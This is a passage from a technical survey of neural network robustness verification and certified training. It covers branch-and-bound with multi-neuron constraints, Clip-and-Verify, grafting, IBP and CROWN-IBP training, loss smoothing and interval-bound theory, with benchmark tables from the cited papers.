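The example needs no split if the verifier considers the two neurons together. If a is the output of the first neuron and b is the output of the second, then b ≤ a/2 for every x in [−1, 1], because b is zero until x reaches 0.5 and then climbs to 0.5 while a climbs to 1. The margin, a − b + 0.25, is therefore at least a/2 + 0.25, and so at least 0.25, which is the exact minimum. Relaxing the neurons one at a time permits a = 0 and b = 0.25 at x = 0. This combination can't occur in the real network, and the inequality rules it out.

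Ferrari and colleagues' verifier, MN-BaB, adds such multi-neuron constraints to branch and bound and enforces them with a further set of multipliers. Each bound takes longer to compute, but the verifier needs far fewer. On two residual networks for CIFAR-10, the constraints cut the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude.

ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B share an architecture. Ferrari and colleagues trained both adversarially, ResNet6-A with attacks of radius 4/255 and ResNet6-B with stronger attacks of radius 8/255. Natural accuracy is 84% for ResNet6-A and 79% for ResNet6-B. The table shows certified accuracy at radius 1/255, as a percentage of the first 100 test images. BaBSR and ACS are rules for choosing which neuron to split.

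| Verifier | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting, neurons relaxed singly | 30 | 58 |
| No splitting, multi-neuron constraints | 39 | 61 |
| BaBSR splitting, neurons relaxed singly | 42 | 61 |
| BaBSR splitting, multi-neuron constraints | 47 | 63 |
| ACS splitting with cost adjustment, multi-neuron constraints | 55 | 67 |
| Limit set by attacks | 75 | 71 |

All the techniques combined raise ResNet6-A from 30% to 55%. Heavier regularisation alone brings the same architecture to 58% without any splits, but lowers natural accuracy by five points. This compares only one pair of networks on 100 images, but it suggests that much can depend on training.

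The small test also affects the headline result, a relative improvement of up to 28% in certified accuracy over earlier verifiers. This figure matches the result on ResNet8-A, a deeper network, where β-CROWN certified 18 of 100 images and MN-BaB certified 23. On the smallest networks, branch and bound did not give the best results. ERAN, an older tool that combines multi-neuron constraints with a mixed-integer solver, certified 73.2% on a small MNIST network, while MN-BaB certified at most 71.0%.

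### Choosing the neuron

Trying every possible split and keeping the best one, known as full strong branching, takes too long on all but the smallest networks. BaBSR, Bunel and colleagues' rule for ReLU splitting, instead makes a quick local estimate of how much each split would raise the bound. In the example, the second neuron's chord adds a constant of −0.375 to the bound, measured against the neuron's own input, while the first neuron's lower line passes through the origin and adds no constant. A rule based on these constants picks the second neuron, which is the right choice.

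Several later rules refine the estimate. Filtered smart branching shortlists neurons with BaBSR and evaluates only those more precisely. Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network to imitate full strong branching at a fraction of its running time. Ferrari and colleagues object that collecting the training data takes a lot of computation and that it is still unclear how well a learned rule transfers to other networks. Their rule, ACS, gives higher scores to neurons that appear in multi-neuron constraints on which the current bound depends heavily. They also divide each neuron's score by the expected computation for splitting it, since a split in an early layer can force the verifier to recompute more.

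On ResNet6-A with multi-neuron constraints, filtered smart branching certifies 45 images, BaBSR 47 and ACS 51. Dividing the ACS score by the computation each split requires raises its total to 55.

### Clip-and-Verify

After a split, the old bounds on the other hidden neurons still hold, but they are looser than they need to be because the verifier computed them for the whole box. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues explain in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) that existing verifiers mostly keep these bounds because recomputing them for every subproblem takes too long. They put the time for a full recomputation at ten seconds per subproblem for a network with a few thousand hidden neurons.

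Their method instead uses the split as a linear constraint on the input. For a neuron in the first layer the constraint is exact. For deeper neurons the verifier already has linear bounds in terms of the input, and these give a constraint that every point in the subproblem must satisfy. Clip-and-Verify applies it in two ways:

- Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains all the points satisfying the constraint. The verifier then re-evaluates its stored linear bounds on the smaller box, which takes about 0.3 seconds where a full recomputation takes ten.
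- Complete clipping keeps the constraint as it is and tightens the bounds of individual neurons directly.

With relaxed clipping, the poor split in the example is enough to certify the input. When the first neuron is inactive, x ≤ 0 and the box shrinks to [−1, 0]. The second neuron is then always inactive, and the margin is 0.25. When the first neuron is active, the box shrinks to [0, 1]. The chord of the second neuron becomes 0.5x, so the margin is at least x − 0.5x + 0.25, which is at least 0.25. Multipliers alone gave a lower bound of 0 in both cases.

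Complete clipping solves a small optimisation problem for each neuron. To find the minimum of a·x + c over a box with centre x̂ and half-widths ε_j, subject to g·x + h ≤ 0, the verifier maximises

(a + βg)·x̂ − Σ_j |a_j + βg_j| ε_j + c + βh

over β ≥ 0. As a function of β this is concave and made of straight pieces, with kinks only at the values −a_j/g_j, so sorting those values is enough to find the exact maximum. With several constraints the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi when they stopped it after ten iterations.

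The difference between relaxed and complete clipping matters for images. Suppose n inputs each range over [−1, 1], and a split requires their sum to be at most zero. With two or more inputs, relaxed clipping leaves the box unchanged, because any one input can still reach 1 if the others are low enough. Complete clipping, however, lowers the upper bound of a neuron that computes the same sum from n to 0. Zhou and colleagues use complete clipping in their plotted ReLU-splitting experiments.

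They tested it on top of β-CROWN and of BICCOS, a newer verifier that adds inequalities derived from conflicts between neuron states. All four versions ran on the same hardware. The entries are numbers of verified properties:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
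| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

The gains are consistent but modest. They are at most five percentage points on the two larger benchmarks, which have 200 properties each. On seven older MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, adding clipping to BICCOS raises certified accuracy by at most one percentage point, and on four of them there is no gain.

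The paper's most striking result, a 96% cut in subproblems, comes from input splitting on the control benchmark lsnc, where complete clipping reduced the number of boxes from 142 million to 5.3 million. Total time fell much less, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each box takes longer. On another benchmark, nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of boxes but nearly doubled the running time. It helped more on some harder control problems. On the largest of three, a model of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), complete clipping finished in about 29 hours, while neither the plain verifier nor relaxed clipping finished within three days.

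VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, provides independent comparisons. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers evaluate all tools on hardware of equal cost and how participants fix their settings before the final test sets become public. According to Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won that edition with Clip-and-Verify as one of its components. In the 2026 edition, the organisers again ran every tool themselves, using parameters supplied by the tools' developers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The competition ranks complete tools, so α,β-CROWN's win doesn't show how much clipping contributed. The comparison on shared hardware is better evidence for that.

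### Penalties on unstable neurons

Training can also reduce the number of neurons that need splitting. A neuron is unstable for an image when the product of its bounds, l·u, is negative. In 2019 Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues introduced the ReLU-stability loss, which penalizes instability by adding −tanh(1 + l·u) to the training loss for every neuron. This term is close to −1 for safely stable neurons and close to 1 for very unstable ones. Because tanh flattens out at both ends, the penalty does little to stabilize a very unstable neuron, and at l·u = −5 its slope is only about 0.001.

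IBP-R, a method from 2022, penalises the size of the relaxation. The triangle between an unstable ReLU and its chord has area −l·u/2, and stable neurons have no triangle. IBP-R computes l and u with interval bounds, sums −l·u over all unstable neurons and adds a multiple of the sum to the adversarial training loss. In the example network, the two neurons would contribute 1 and 0.75 to the sum.

If μ is the centre of a neuron's interval and r its half-width, then −l·u = r² − μ². Training can therefore reduce the penalty by narrowing the interval or moving its centre away from zero. Unlike the tanh version, this penalty acts most strongly on the neurons with the largest relaxation error.

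De Palma re-ran IBP-R on CNN7 with four repetitions per setting. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reached a natural accuracy of 79.55% and a certified accuracy of 60.84%, give or take 0.70 points. A CNN7 trained by adversarial training alone has a natural accuracy almost nine points higher, at 88.23%, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The two certified accuracies come from different numbers of images, but that is very unlikely to explain a gap of almost 60 points. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, both gaps are smaller. IBP-R reaches a certified accuracy of 25.95% and a natural accuracy of 41.10%, compared with 17.4% and 47.18% for adversarial training.

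These results are close to those of MTL-IBP. In the same set of runs, MTL-IBP certifies 63.21% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a clear lead of more than two points at almost the same natural accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the difference is within the margin of error. At the larger radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma describes IBP-R's trade-off as significantly worse and therefore leaves IBP-R out of the distillation experiments.

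### Replacing ReLUs with linear units

Linearity grafting, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022, goes further by replacing selected ReLUs with a linear function γz + ω, where the slope γ and offset ω are learned parameters. A linear unit needs no relaxation or splitting, whatever its bounds.

In the example, suppose training replaces the second ReLU with 0.4z, where z = x − 0.5 as before. The margin becomes ReLU(x) − 0.4x + 0.45, and linear bounds with s = 0.4 certify it at 0.45 without a split. The replacement also changes the function, which happens to help here, raising the margin at x = −1 from 0.25 to 0.85. If training instead replaced the ReLU with its chord, the margin would be ReLU(x) − 0.25x, which is 0 at x = 0, and the relaxation error would have become a real weakness of the network. Because grafting changes the function, the network needs further training afterward to recover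 its accuracy.

Chen and colleagues chose ReLUs that were often unstable and seemed unimportant. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, argue for choosing influential ones, since these contribute most to the looseness of the bounds. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network adversarially.
2. Compute bounds for every neuron on 2,000 to 4,000 training images. Count how often each neuron is unstable, and record the largest value of |w|·(u − l), where w is a weight that connects it to a selected neuron in the next layer.
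3. Starting from the last hidden layer and working backwards, select neurons that are often unstable and score high on this measure, then fill up the quota with the most unstable of the rest.
4. Replace their ReLUs with linear units and continue adversarial training.

An optional slope loss pushes the slope of each neuron's chord, u/(u − l), away from one half and towards 0 or 1. If the interval [l, u] has centre μ and half-width r, this slope is 1/2 + μ/(2r). The loss therefore depends only on how far the interval's centre is from zero relative to its width, so shrinking an interval centred on zero would not reduce it.

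Han and Kim tested two large convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The larger one, ConvHuge, has 17 million parameters. Certified accuracy is measured on the first 1,000 test images with a limit of 300 seconds. The last column gives the share of unstable neurons. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Network and training | Natural | Adversarial | Certified | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
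| ConvBig, adversarial training only | 86.76 | 73.98 | 1.5 | 17.75 |
| ConvBig, grafting as in 2022 | 77.73 | 61.52 | 35.3 | 5.99 |
| ConvBig, Han and Kim | 74.31 | 58.33 | 46.2 | 5.57 |
| ConvBig, Han and Kim with slope loss | 69.39 | 55.88 | 50.6 | 2.94 |
| ConvHuge, adversarial training only | 89.56 | 74.06 | 0.2 | 17.32 |
| ConvHuge, grafting as in 2022 | 78.65 | 62.17 | 9.4 | 9.21 |
| ConvHuge, Han and Kim | 79.62 | 62.62 | 32.3 | 8.80 |
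| ConvHuge, Han and Kim with slope loss | 68.86 | 55.80 | 51.4 | 1.21 |

On ConvHuge, the two selection rules leave almost the same share of neurons unstable, but one gives more than three times the certified accuracy of the other, and its natural accuracy is a point higher. Certified accuracy evidently depends on which neurons remain unstable, and their number alone predicts it poorly.

The rows with the slope loss are harder to interpret because those runs also penalise large weights and prune 30% of the small ones. The ReLU-stability loss is harder to interpret for the same reason, since Han and Kim added it to the 2022 version of grafting together with the weight penalty and pruning. On ConvBig, that combination raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 41.3%, but the share of unstable neurons stayed at about 6%, so something other than the number of unstable neurons must account for the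 gain.

A separate comparison on ConvBig varies the selection rule and the penalty independently and keeps the extras in every run:

| Selection rule | Penalty | Natural | Certified | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 rule | ReLU-stability loss | 77.04 | 41.3 | 6.73 |
| 2022 rule | slope loss | 75.37 | 45.4 | 4.60 |
| Han and Kim | ReLU-stability loss | 71.55 | 49.7 | 5.83 |
| Han and Kim | slope loss | 69.14 | 50.6 | 2.94 |

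From the top row to the bottom, certified accuracy rises by 9.3 points and natural accuracy falls by 7.9, and whenever one rises, the other falls. These four runs therefore can't show whether the newer rule is better or is only at a different point on the same trade-off. On CNN-B, a smaller network, the rule makes little difference. Selecting the neurons with the lowest influence scores certifies 51.7% of images, and selecting those with the highest certifies 52.0%.

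### What the network loses

On a box where no neuron is unstable, the network is a linear function. This need not do much harm at a small radius, because a ReLU can be active throughout the box around one image and inactive throughout the box around another, so the network can still be nonlinear between them. As the radius grows, the boxes take up more of the input space and leave less of it where the network can be nonlinear. Grafting is a stronger restriction than either penalty, because a grafted unit is linear for every input. Han and Kim attribute the loss of natural accuracy to reduced expressivity.

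In the ConvHuge runs, the attack fails on 74.06% of images after adversarial training alone, but the verifier can prove almost none of them robust. With grafting and the slope loss, the attack fails on 55.80% of images, and the verifier proves 51.4% robust. The proofs now cover nearly all the images that could be robust, but the attack succeeds on about 18 percentage points more images than before, and no verifier can prove these robust.

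The clearest failure is on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Han and Kim's method with the slope loss leaves only 0.25% of neurons unstable, but the resulting network is certified on just 81.8% of images. The 2022 rule with the ReLU-stability loss leaves 5.05% unstable, and its network is certified on 95.3%. The first network also has lower adversarial accuracy (86.65% against 97.70%), so at least part of the gap in certification arises because it is actually less robust.

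The loss is not inevitable. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the same two methods leave 1.61% and 3.99% of neurons unstable. The network with fewer unstable neurons certifies 68.0% of images, compared with 60.0% for the other. Its natural accuracy is only 0.7 points lower, and its adversarial accuracy is almost the same.

Han and Kim also compare grafting with methods that train on verifier bounds, using CNN-B on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The last row shows a network trained with Mao and colleagues' benchmark code.

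| Training | Natural | Adversarial | Certified | Unstable | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 61.47 | 51.78 | 49.5 | 1.45 | 77 |
| Grafting, no slope loss | 73.16 | 57.17 | 51.6 | 5.08 | 39 |
| MTL-IBP | 71.52 | 62.01 | 57.0 | 7.43 | 183 |
| CTBENCH | 70.99 | 61.06 | 58.3 | 5.71 | 184 |

The network with the fewest unstable neurons certifies the fewest images, and the network with the most certifies the second most. With IBP training, the verifier can prove almost every robust image, but the network is robust on fewer images. MTL-IBP keeps five times as many neurons unstable as IBP, so the verifier has more splitting to do, but the network's higher adversarial accuracy more than makes up for the images that the verifier fails to settle. Grafting has the best natural accuracy of the four and by far the shortest training time, but its certified accuracy is five to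 seven points lower than that of the two methods that combine attacks with bounds.

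## Training on guaranteed bounds of the worst-case loss

Certified training puts a guaranteed bound on the margin into the training loss, so each gradient step directly optimizes the quantity that a proof needs. Linear grafting and penalties on unstable neurons make a network easier to verify, but they don't add such a bound to the loss.

### The certified loss

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. In terms of the margins m_i, the loss at an input x with correct class y is

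L(x) = ln(1 + Σ exp(−m_i(x))),

where the sum runs over all classes i other than y. The loss falls whenever any margin rises. Now suppose a verifier has computed a lower bound b_i on each margin, so that b_i ≤ m_i(x) for every x in the box. Then exp(−m_i(x)) ≤ exp(−b_i), and therefore

L(x) ≤ ln(1 + Σ exp(−b_i)).

The right-hand side is the certified loss. It does not depend on x, so it is also an upper bound on the largest loss in the box.

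The small example network has one margin, whose minimum is 0.25, so the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^−0.25), or about 0.58. The IBP bound of −0.25 gives a certified loss of 0.83, and the best linear bound, 0, gives 0.69. With more than two classes, the certified loss can also exceed the worst-case loss because it combines the minima of the margins as if they all occurred at the same input, when they may occur at different ones.

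A certified loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 guarantees that every b_i is positive, which certifies the input. An input can also be certified at a higher loss, since with ten classes all nine bounds can be positive while the loss is anywhere up to ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Minimising the certified loss is therefore not quite the same as maximising the number of certified inputs.

Any verifier with usable gradients can provide the bounds for training. Backpropagation handles the matrix products, absolute values and maxima in IBP as it does ordinary network layers. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for standard training, 3.5 seconds for IBP, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven PGD steps, and two minutes for an earlier certified method that uses linear bounds.

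### IBP training and its schedules

The certified loss on its own is hard to minimise from a random start, because the bounds of an untrained network are extremely loose. Gowal and colleagues therefore train on a weighted sum,

κ · (natural loss) + (1 − κ) · (certified loss at radius ε),

and change both κ and ε as training proceeds. On CIFAR-10 they use 100,000 steps:

1. For the first 5,000 steps, the warm-up, κ = 1 and ε = 0. This is standard training.
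2. Over the next 50,000 steps, ε rises linearly from 0 to the training radius. Over the same steps κ falls linearly to 0.5 or 0, whichever gives the better network in the end.
3. For the remaining 45,000 steps, both stay fixed while the learning rate drops twice by a factor of ten.

Halfway through the ramp, the network trains at half the final radius, and if the final κ is 0.5, the certified loss has a weight of one quarter. The training radius is often larger than the test radius. It is 10% larger on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST a network trained at 0.4 gave the best result when tested at 0.3.

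The gradual increase in ε is essential to this recipe. When Gowal and colleagues left it out on MNIST at ε = 0.4, no network exceeded 11.35% accuracy. A network can reach that figure by predicting "one" for every image, because 11.35% of the test images are ones. Its interval bounds are also perfectly tight, since a constant output has an interval of width zero, so IBP training can easily get stuck at this solution.

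With the schedules in place, the networks adapt to the crude bounds. Gowal and colleagues compared the share of test inputs that IBP certifies with the share that a mixed-integer solver certifies on the same networks, in percent:

| Setting | IBP | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.08 | 97.77 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.79 | 91.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.12 | 50.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.56 | 32.04 |

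The computationally intensive solver helps much only at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the network had a certified accuracy about ten percentage points above the best published figure at the time, but misclassified half of the unperturbed test images.

### CROWN-IBP and loss fusion

IBP bounds are at their worst early in training, which is where tighter bounds should help most. CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows this idea. It computes the bounds of the hidden neurons with IBP and then makes a single backward pass with linear bounds to get the margins. During the ramp it mixes the two kinds of margin bound:

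b_i = (ε/ε_target) · (IBP bound) + (1 − ε/ε_target) · (linear bound).

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss remains certified throughout. The weight on the linear bound shrinks as ε grows, and once ε reaches its target, the method is plain IBP training.

The backward pass carries one linear function for every wrong class, nine for CIFAR-10 and 199 for TinyImageNet. Loss fusion, which Xu, Shi and colleagues added later in 2020, removes this factor by treating the loss as the last step of the network and bounding that single number. Each term exp(−m_i) is a convex function of the margin m_i, so a chord drawn over the margin's interval lies above it. The chords add up to one linear function of all the margins, and one backward pass bounds that function. The chords make the bound somewhat looser.

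*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It reports a certified accuracy of 33.06% for the original CROWN-IBP after 3,200 epochs and 33.38% for the version with loss fusion after 2,000. Both are higher than the 31.56% of Gowal and colleagues, but natural accuracy was about 46%, down from 49.49% in Gowal and colleagues' result.

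### Shorter training

Thousands of epochs are a lot for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues traced the need for them to two problems.

One is the size of the bounds at the start. In an affine layer with n inputs per neuron, the expected width of an output interval is n·E|W| times the expected width of an input interval, where E|W| is the average absolute weight. A ReLU then halves the width on average. Each layer therefore multiplies the width by

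(n/2) · E|W|.

Shi and colleagues calculate a factor of √n/4 for Xavier initialisation, a common default. The factor is about 8.5 for a 3-by-3 convolution with 128 input channels (n = 1,152) and 45 for a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs. Their IBP initialisation draws the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

The other problem is dead neurons. A ReLU that is inactive throughout the box outputs an interval of width zero, so IBP training tends to switch neurons off, which reduces the network's capacity. Batch normalisation counteracts this by moving the centre of a layer's intervals back towards zero. Earlier work used it in only some layers or some models, while Shi and colleagues put it after every hidden layer.

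They also add two penalties while ε increases, and fade both out as it approaches its target. The first applies when a layer's average interval is much wider than the input's. The second applies when active neurons contribute much more, or much less, than inactive ones to the layer's mean and variance.

The table shows the effect of each change for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each row gives percentages averaged over five runs of 160 epochs.

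| Training | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| IBP without batch normalisation | 42.92 | 30.57 |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 42.79 | 30.79 |
| Batch normalisation after every hidden layer | 46.20 | 32.99 |
| As above, with IBP initialisation | 45.41 | 32.37 |
| As above, with both penalties but no IBP initialisation | 47.55 | 33.66 |
| All changes together | 48.28 | 34.42 |

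Batch normalisation accounts for more than half of the gain. With it, plain IBP gets within 0.1 points of the original CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy in a twentieth of the epochs. The new initialisation seems to help only alongside the penalties. CROWN-IBP with loss fusion gains little from the short schedule, reaching a certified accuracy of only 30.33% with the same batch normalisation and 160 epochs.

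Shi and colleagues' best run reached a certified accuracy of 34.97%, and training took about a twentieth of the GPU time of CROWN-IBP with loss fusion. Comparing a best run with single published runs slightly favors the newer method, but its average is also higher. On TinyImageNet with a perturbation radius of 1/255, training for 80 epochs gave a certified accuracy of 17.64%, up from 15.86% with 800 epochs in earlier work.

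### Why looser bounds often train better networks

CROWN-IBP returns to pure IBP at the end of the ramp, which seems odd when a tighter bound is available. But training on tighter bounds all the way through usually gives worse networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, tested this with five relaxations. Besides IBP and CROWN (the linear bounds with the area rule, also known as DeepPoly), they used three others:

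- hBox handles affine layers exactly and falls back on constant bounds for unstable ReLUs.
- DeepZ gives the lower line of an unstable ReLU the same slope as the chord.
- CROWN-IBP (R) uses the CROWN-IBP margin bound throughout training, without the switch to IBP.

Tightness is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, measured on an ordinarily trained MNIST network. The last two columns show the certified accuracy, in percent, of small convolutional networks that were each trained and certified with the same relaxation.

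| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2 | out of memory |

IBP also did best in three of the four other settings. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), where CROWN-IBP (R) certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

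Tightness in itself cannot be what hurts. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so it certifies every input that IBP certifies on the same network. Take the weights for which IBP certifies the most inputs. hBox certifies at least as many with those weights, so its own best weights can only be as good or better. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem for any pair of relaxations where one is strictly tighter. Training with hBox nevertheless gives worse results, so gradient descent must be failing to find weights that exist. (The theorem concerns a fixed set of inputs, so differences in generalisation could in principle play a part too.)

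Two reasons have been proposed for the failure. The first, covered by the first column of ticks in the table, is that the loss can jump as the weights change. Consider a network with one trainable parameter w and output ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x in [−1, 1]. CROWN chooses a lower slope of 0 for the ReLU when w ≤ 0 and a slope of 1 when w > 0, so its lower bound on the output is 1 for w ≤ 0 but w for w > 0. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1 and its gradient points towards larger w, although lowering w to 0 would raise the bound to 1. IBP's bound is exactly 1 for every w between −1 and 1. hBox has a different kind of jump, which occurs when a ReLU becomes stable and the bound switches from constant to exact.

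Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is between the jumps. If training moves the first-layer weights a distance δ along the gradient, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ. The chord's slope, u/(u − l), is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on δ, and each further layer multiplies and adds such ratios. For a network with three affine layers, two ReLU layers and 100 neurons per layer, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives polynomials of degree 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN in the worst case. Such a function can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck. Lee and colleagues, also in 2021, had pointed to non-smoothness, or large variation in the loss along the path of training. Their theory assumes that the loss has no jumps, so it does not cover hBox or CROWN.

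The table is only suggestive evidence for these explanations, since its five relaxations differ in several ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues ran a more controlled test by deliberately loosening IBP. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU, which is continuous, and others widened the intervals by less but in jumps. With a widening of 1 on MNIST, the continuous version certified 80.0%. A version with few jumps certified 81.8%, so the benefit of tighter bounds outweighed the harm from the jumps. With a thousand times as many jumps per unit, certified accuracy fell to 57.0%, even though the bounds were strictly tighter than those of the continuous version. With a widening of 1.5, this last version fell to 11.3%, with the network again giving the same answer for every input, while the continuous version still certified 77.3%.

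The tight relaxations proved difficult to repair. For example, keeping CROWN's lower slope at 1 removes the jumps caused by switching slopes, but creates new ones where a neuron becomes inactive. Jovanović and colleagues tried many such changes on two MNIST networks, and none beat IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, leave the relaxation alone and change the loss surface instead. They replace the loss at weights θ by its average over random weights nearby:

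L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + σz), with z drawn from a standard normal distribution.

Smoothing provably makes local optima less sharp and, if L does not grow too fast, makes the loss continuous and infinitely differentiable.

The one-parameter network shows why this can help. Smoothing its CROWN bound gives a curve with slope

Φ(w/σ) − φ(w/σ)/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.1, the slope at w = 0.1 is about −1.6, which now points towards the better side of the jump. At w = 0.5 the jump is too far away to register, and the slope is still +1.

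The amount of smoothing therefore matters a great deal. On a small adversarially trained network, Balauca and colleagues found that smoothing with σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in the DeepPoly loss, while σ = 5·10⁻⁵ removed it. At σ = 5·10⁻⁴, the loss was almost flat and the useful minimum had disappeared too.

Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE uses only the loss values at randomly perturbed weights, so it also works with relaxations that have no gradients. RGS uses gradients and is up to 40 times faster. In principle gradients can miss a jump: their plain average at w = 0.1 in the example is about +0.84, which still has the wrong sign. In practice RGS did better than PGPE with every relaxation in their main comparison, which gives certified accuracy in percent:

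| Relaxation | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.46 |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.71 |
| DeepPoly | 90.04 | 91.53 | 91.88 |

With smoothing, methods with tighter relaxations rank higher, as one would expect. This is good evidence that the shape of the loss surface causes much of the paradox. The practical gain is modest, since the best smoothed result is only 0.65 points above ordinary IBP training, and smoothing makes IBP worse. Smoothing also requires many loss evaluations per step, on top of a relaxation that already takes more computation than IBP.

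### How IBP training makes its own bounds tight

A well-behaved loss explains why gradient descent can work with IBP, but the bounds must also be tight by the end of training, or they would certify nothing. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows what conditions the weights must meet for the bounds to be tight.

When two affine layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ have no ReLU between them, an input box with half-width ε in every coordinate produces outputs whose exact half-widths are ε times the row sums of |W₂W₁|. IBP takes the absolute value of each matrix separately, so its half-widths are ε times the row sums of |W₂||W₁|. Propagation tightness τ is the exact half-width divided by the IBP half-width. It equals 1 when IBP is exact and is close to 0 when the IBP bounds are very loose. For a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues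 define τ locally, keeping only the neurons that are active at the given input and considering a vanishingly small box.

The running example, m(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.25, has both extreme values of τ. Between 0 and 0.5 only the first neuron is active, so τ = 1. Above 0.5 both are active, and x reaches the margin along two paths with weights +1 and −1. The exact sum is 0, but IBP adds the absolute values and gets 2, so τ = 0. Because IBP misses this cancellation, it returned an interval of width 1 on [0.5, 1], where the margin is constant.

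IBP is exact for two affine layers only if no such cancellation occurs, which means that all paths from a given input to a given output must have the same sign. If this holds, IBP is exact. For example, if every hidden neuron is connected to two inputs and two outputs with nonzero weights, the network cannot compute both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ without losing exactness. More generally, if a network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, exactness leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in W₂W₁ free, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10. Setting weights to zero is one way to avoid this restriction, and Gowal and colleagues found extremely sparse first-layer filters in their IBP-trained networks.

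Random weights are far from satisfying the condition. With a hidden layer of 500 neurons, the ratio of expected half-widths is about 0.056 at initialisation, and it shrinks exponentially with depth. Rescaling the weights does not change the ratio, because both half-widths scale together. Shi and colleagues' initialisation therefore keeps the intervals from exploding but does not make them more accurate relative to the true range.

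Training has to do that. For deep linear networks, Mao and colleagues prove that a small gradient step on the part of the IBP loss caused by the perturbation does not lower τ. The proof assumes, among other things, that all entries of the network have the same tightness, so experiments are better evidence for real networks. The table shows results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with accuracies in percent. The IBP-R accuracies come from earlier work.

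| Training | ε | Tightness | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At both radii, natural accuracy falls as tightness rises. This fits the sign condition, since features that detect differences, such as an edge between a light and a dark patch, rely on weights of opposite sign. Widening the network recovers a little of the lost accuracy.

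Whether the sacrifice raises certified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, IBP-R's certified accuracy is almost eleven points higher than IBP's, even though its tightness is only about a twenty-fifth of IBP's, because branch and bound can make up for loose bounds. At 8/255, IBP's certified accuracy is three points higher. In a finer sweep of radii on a three-layer network, the extra tightness from IBP training likewise lowered certified accuracy for radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255) and raised it from 0.01 upwards.

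### What theory allows interval bounds to prove

The sign condition raises the question of whether accurate networks with tight interval bounds exist. Two theorems seem to contradict each other on this.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved a universal approximation theorem for interval certification. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance t > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box lie within t of the function's true range on that box. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no ReLU network can be "completely" provable by intervals on a certain dataset of three points on a line.

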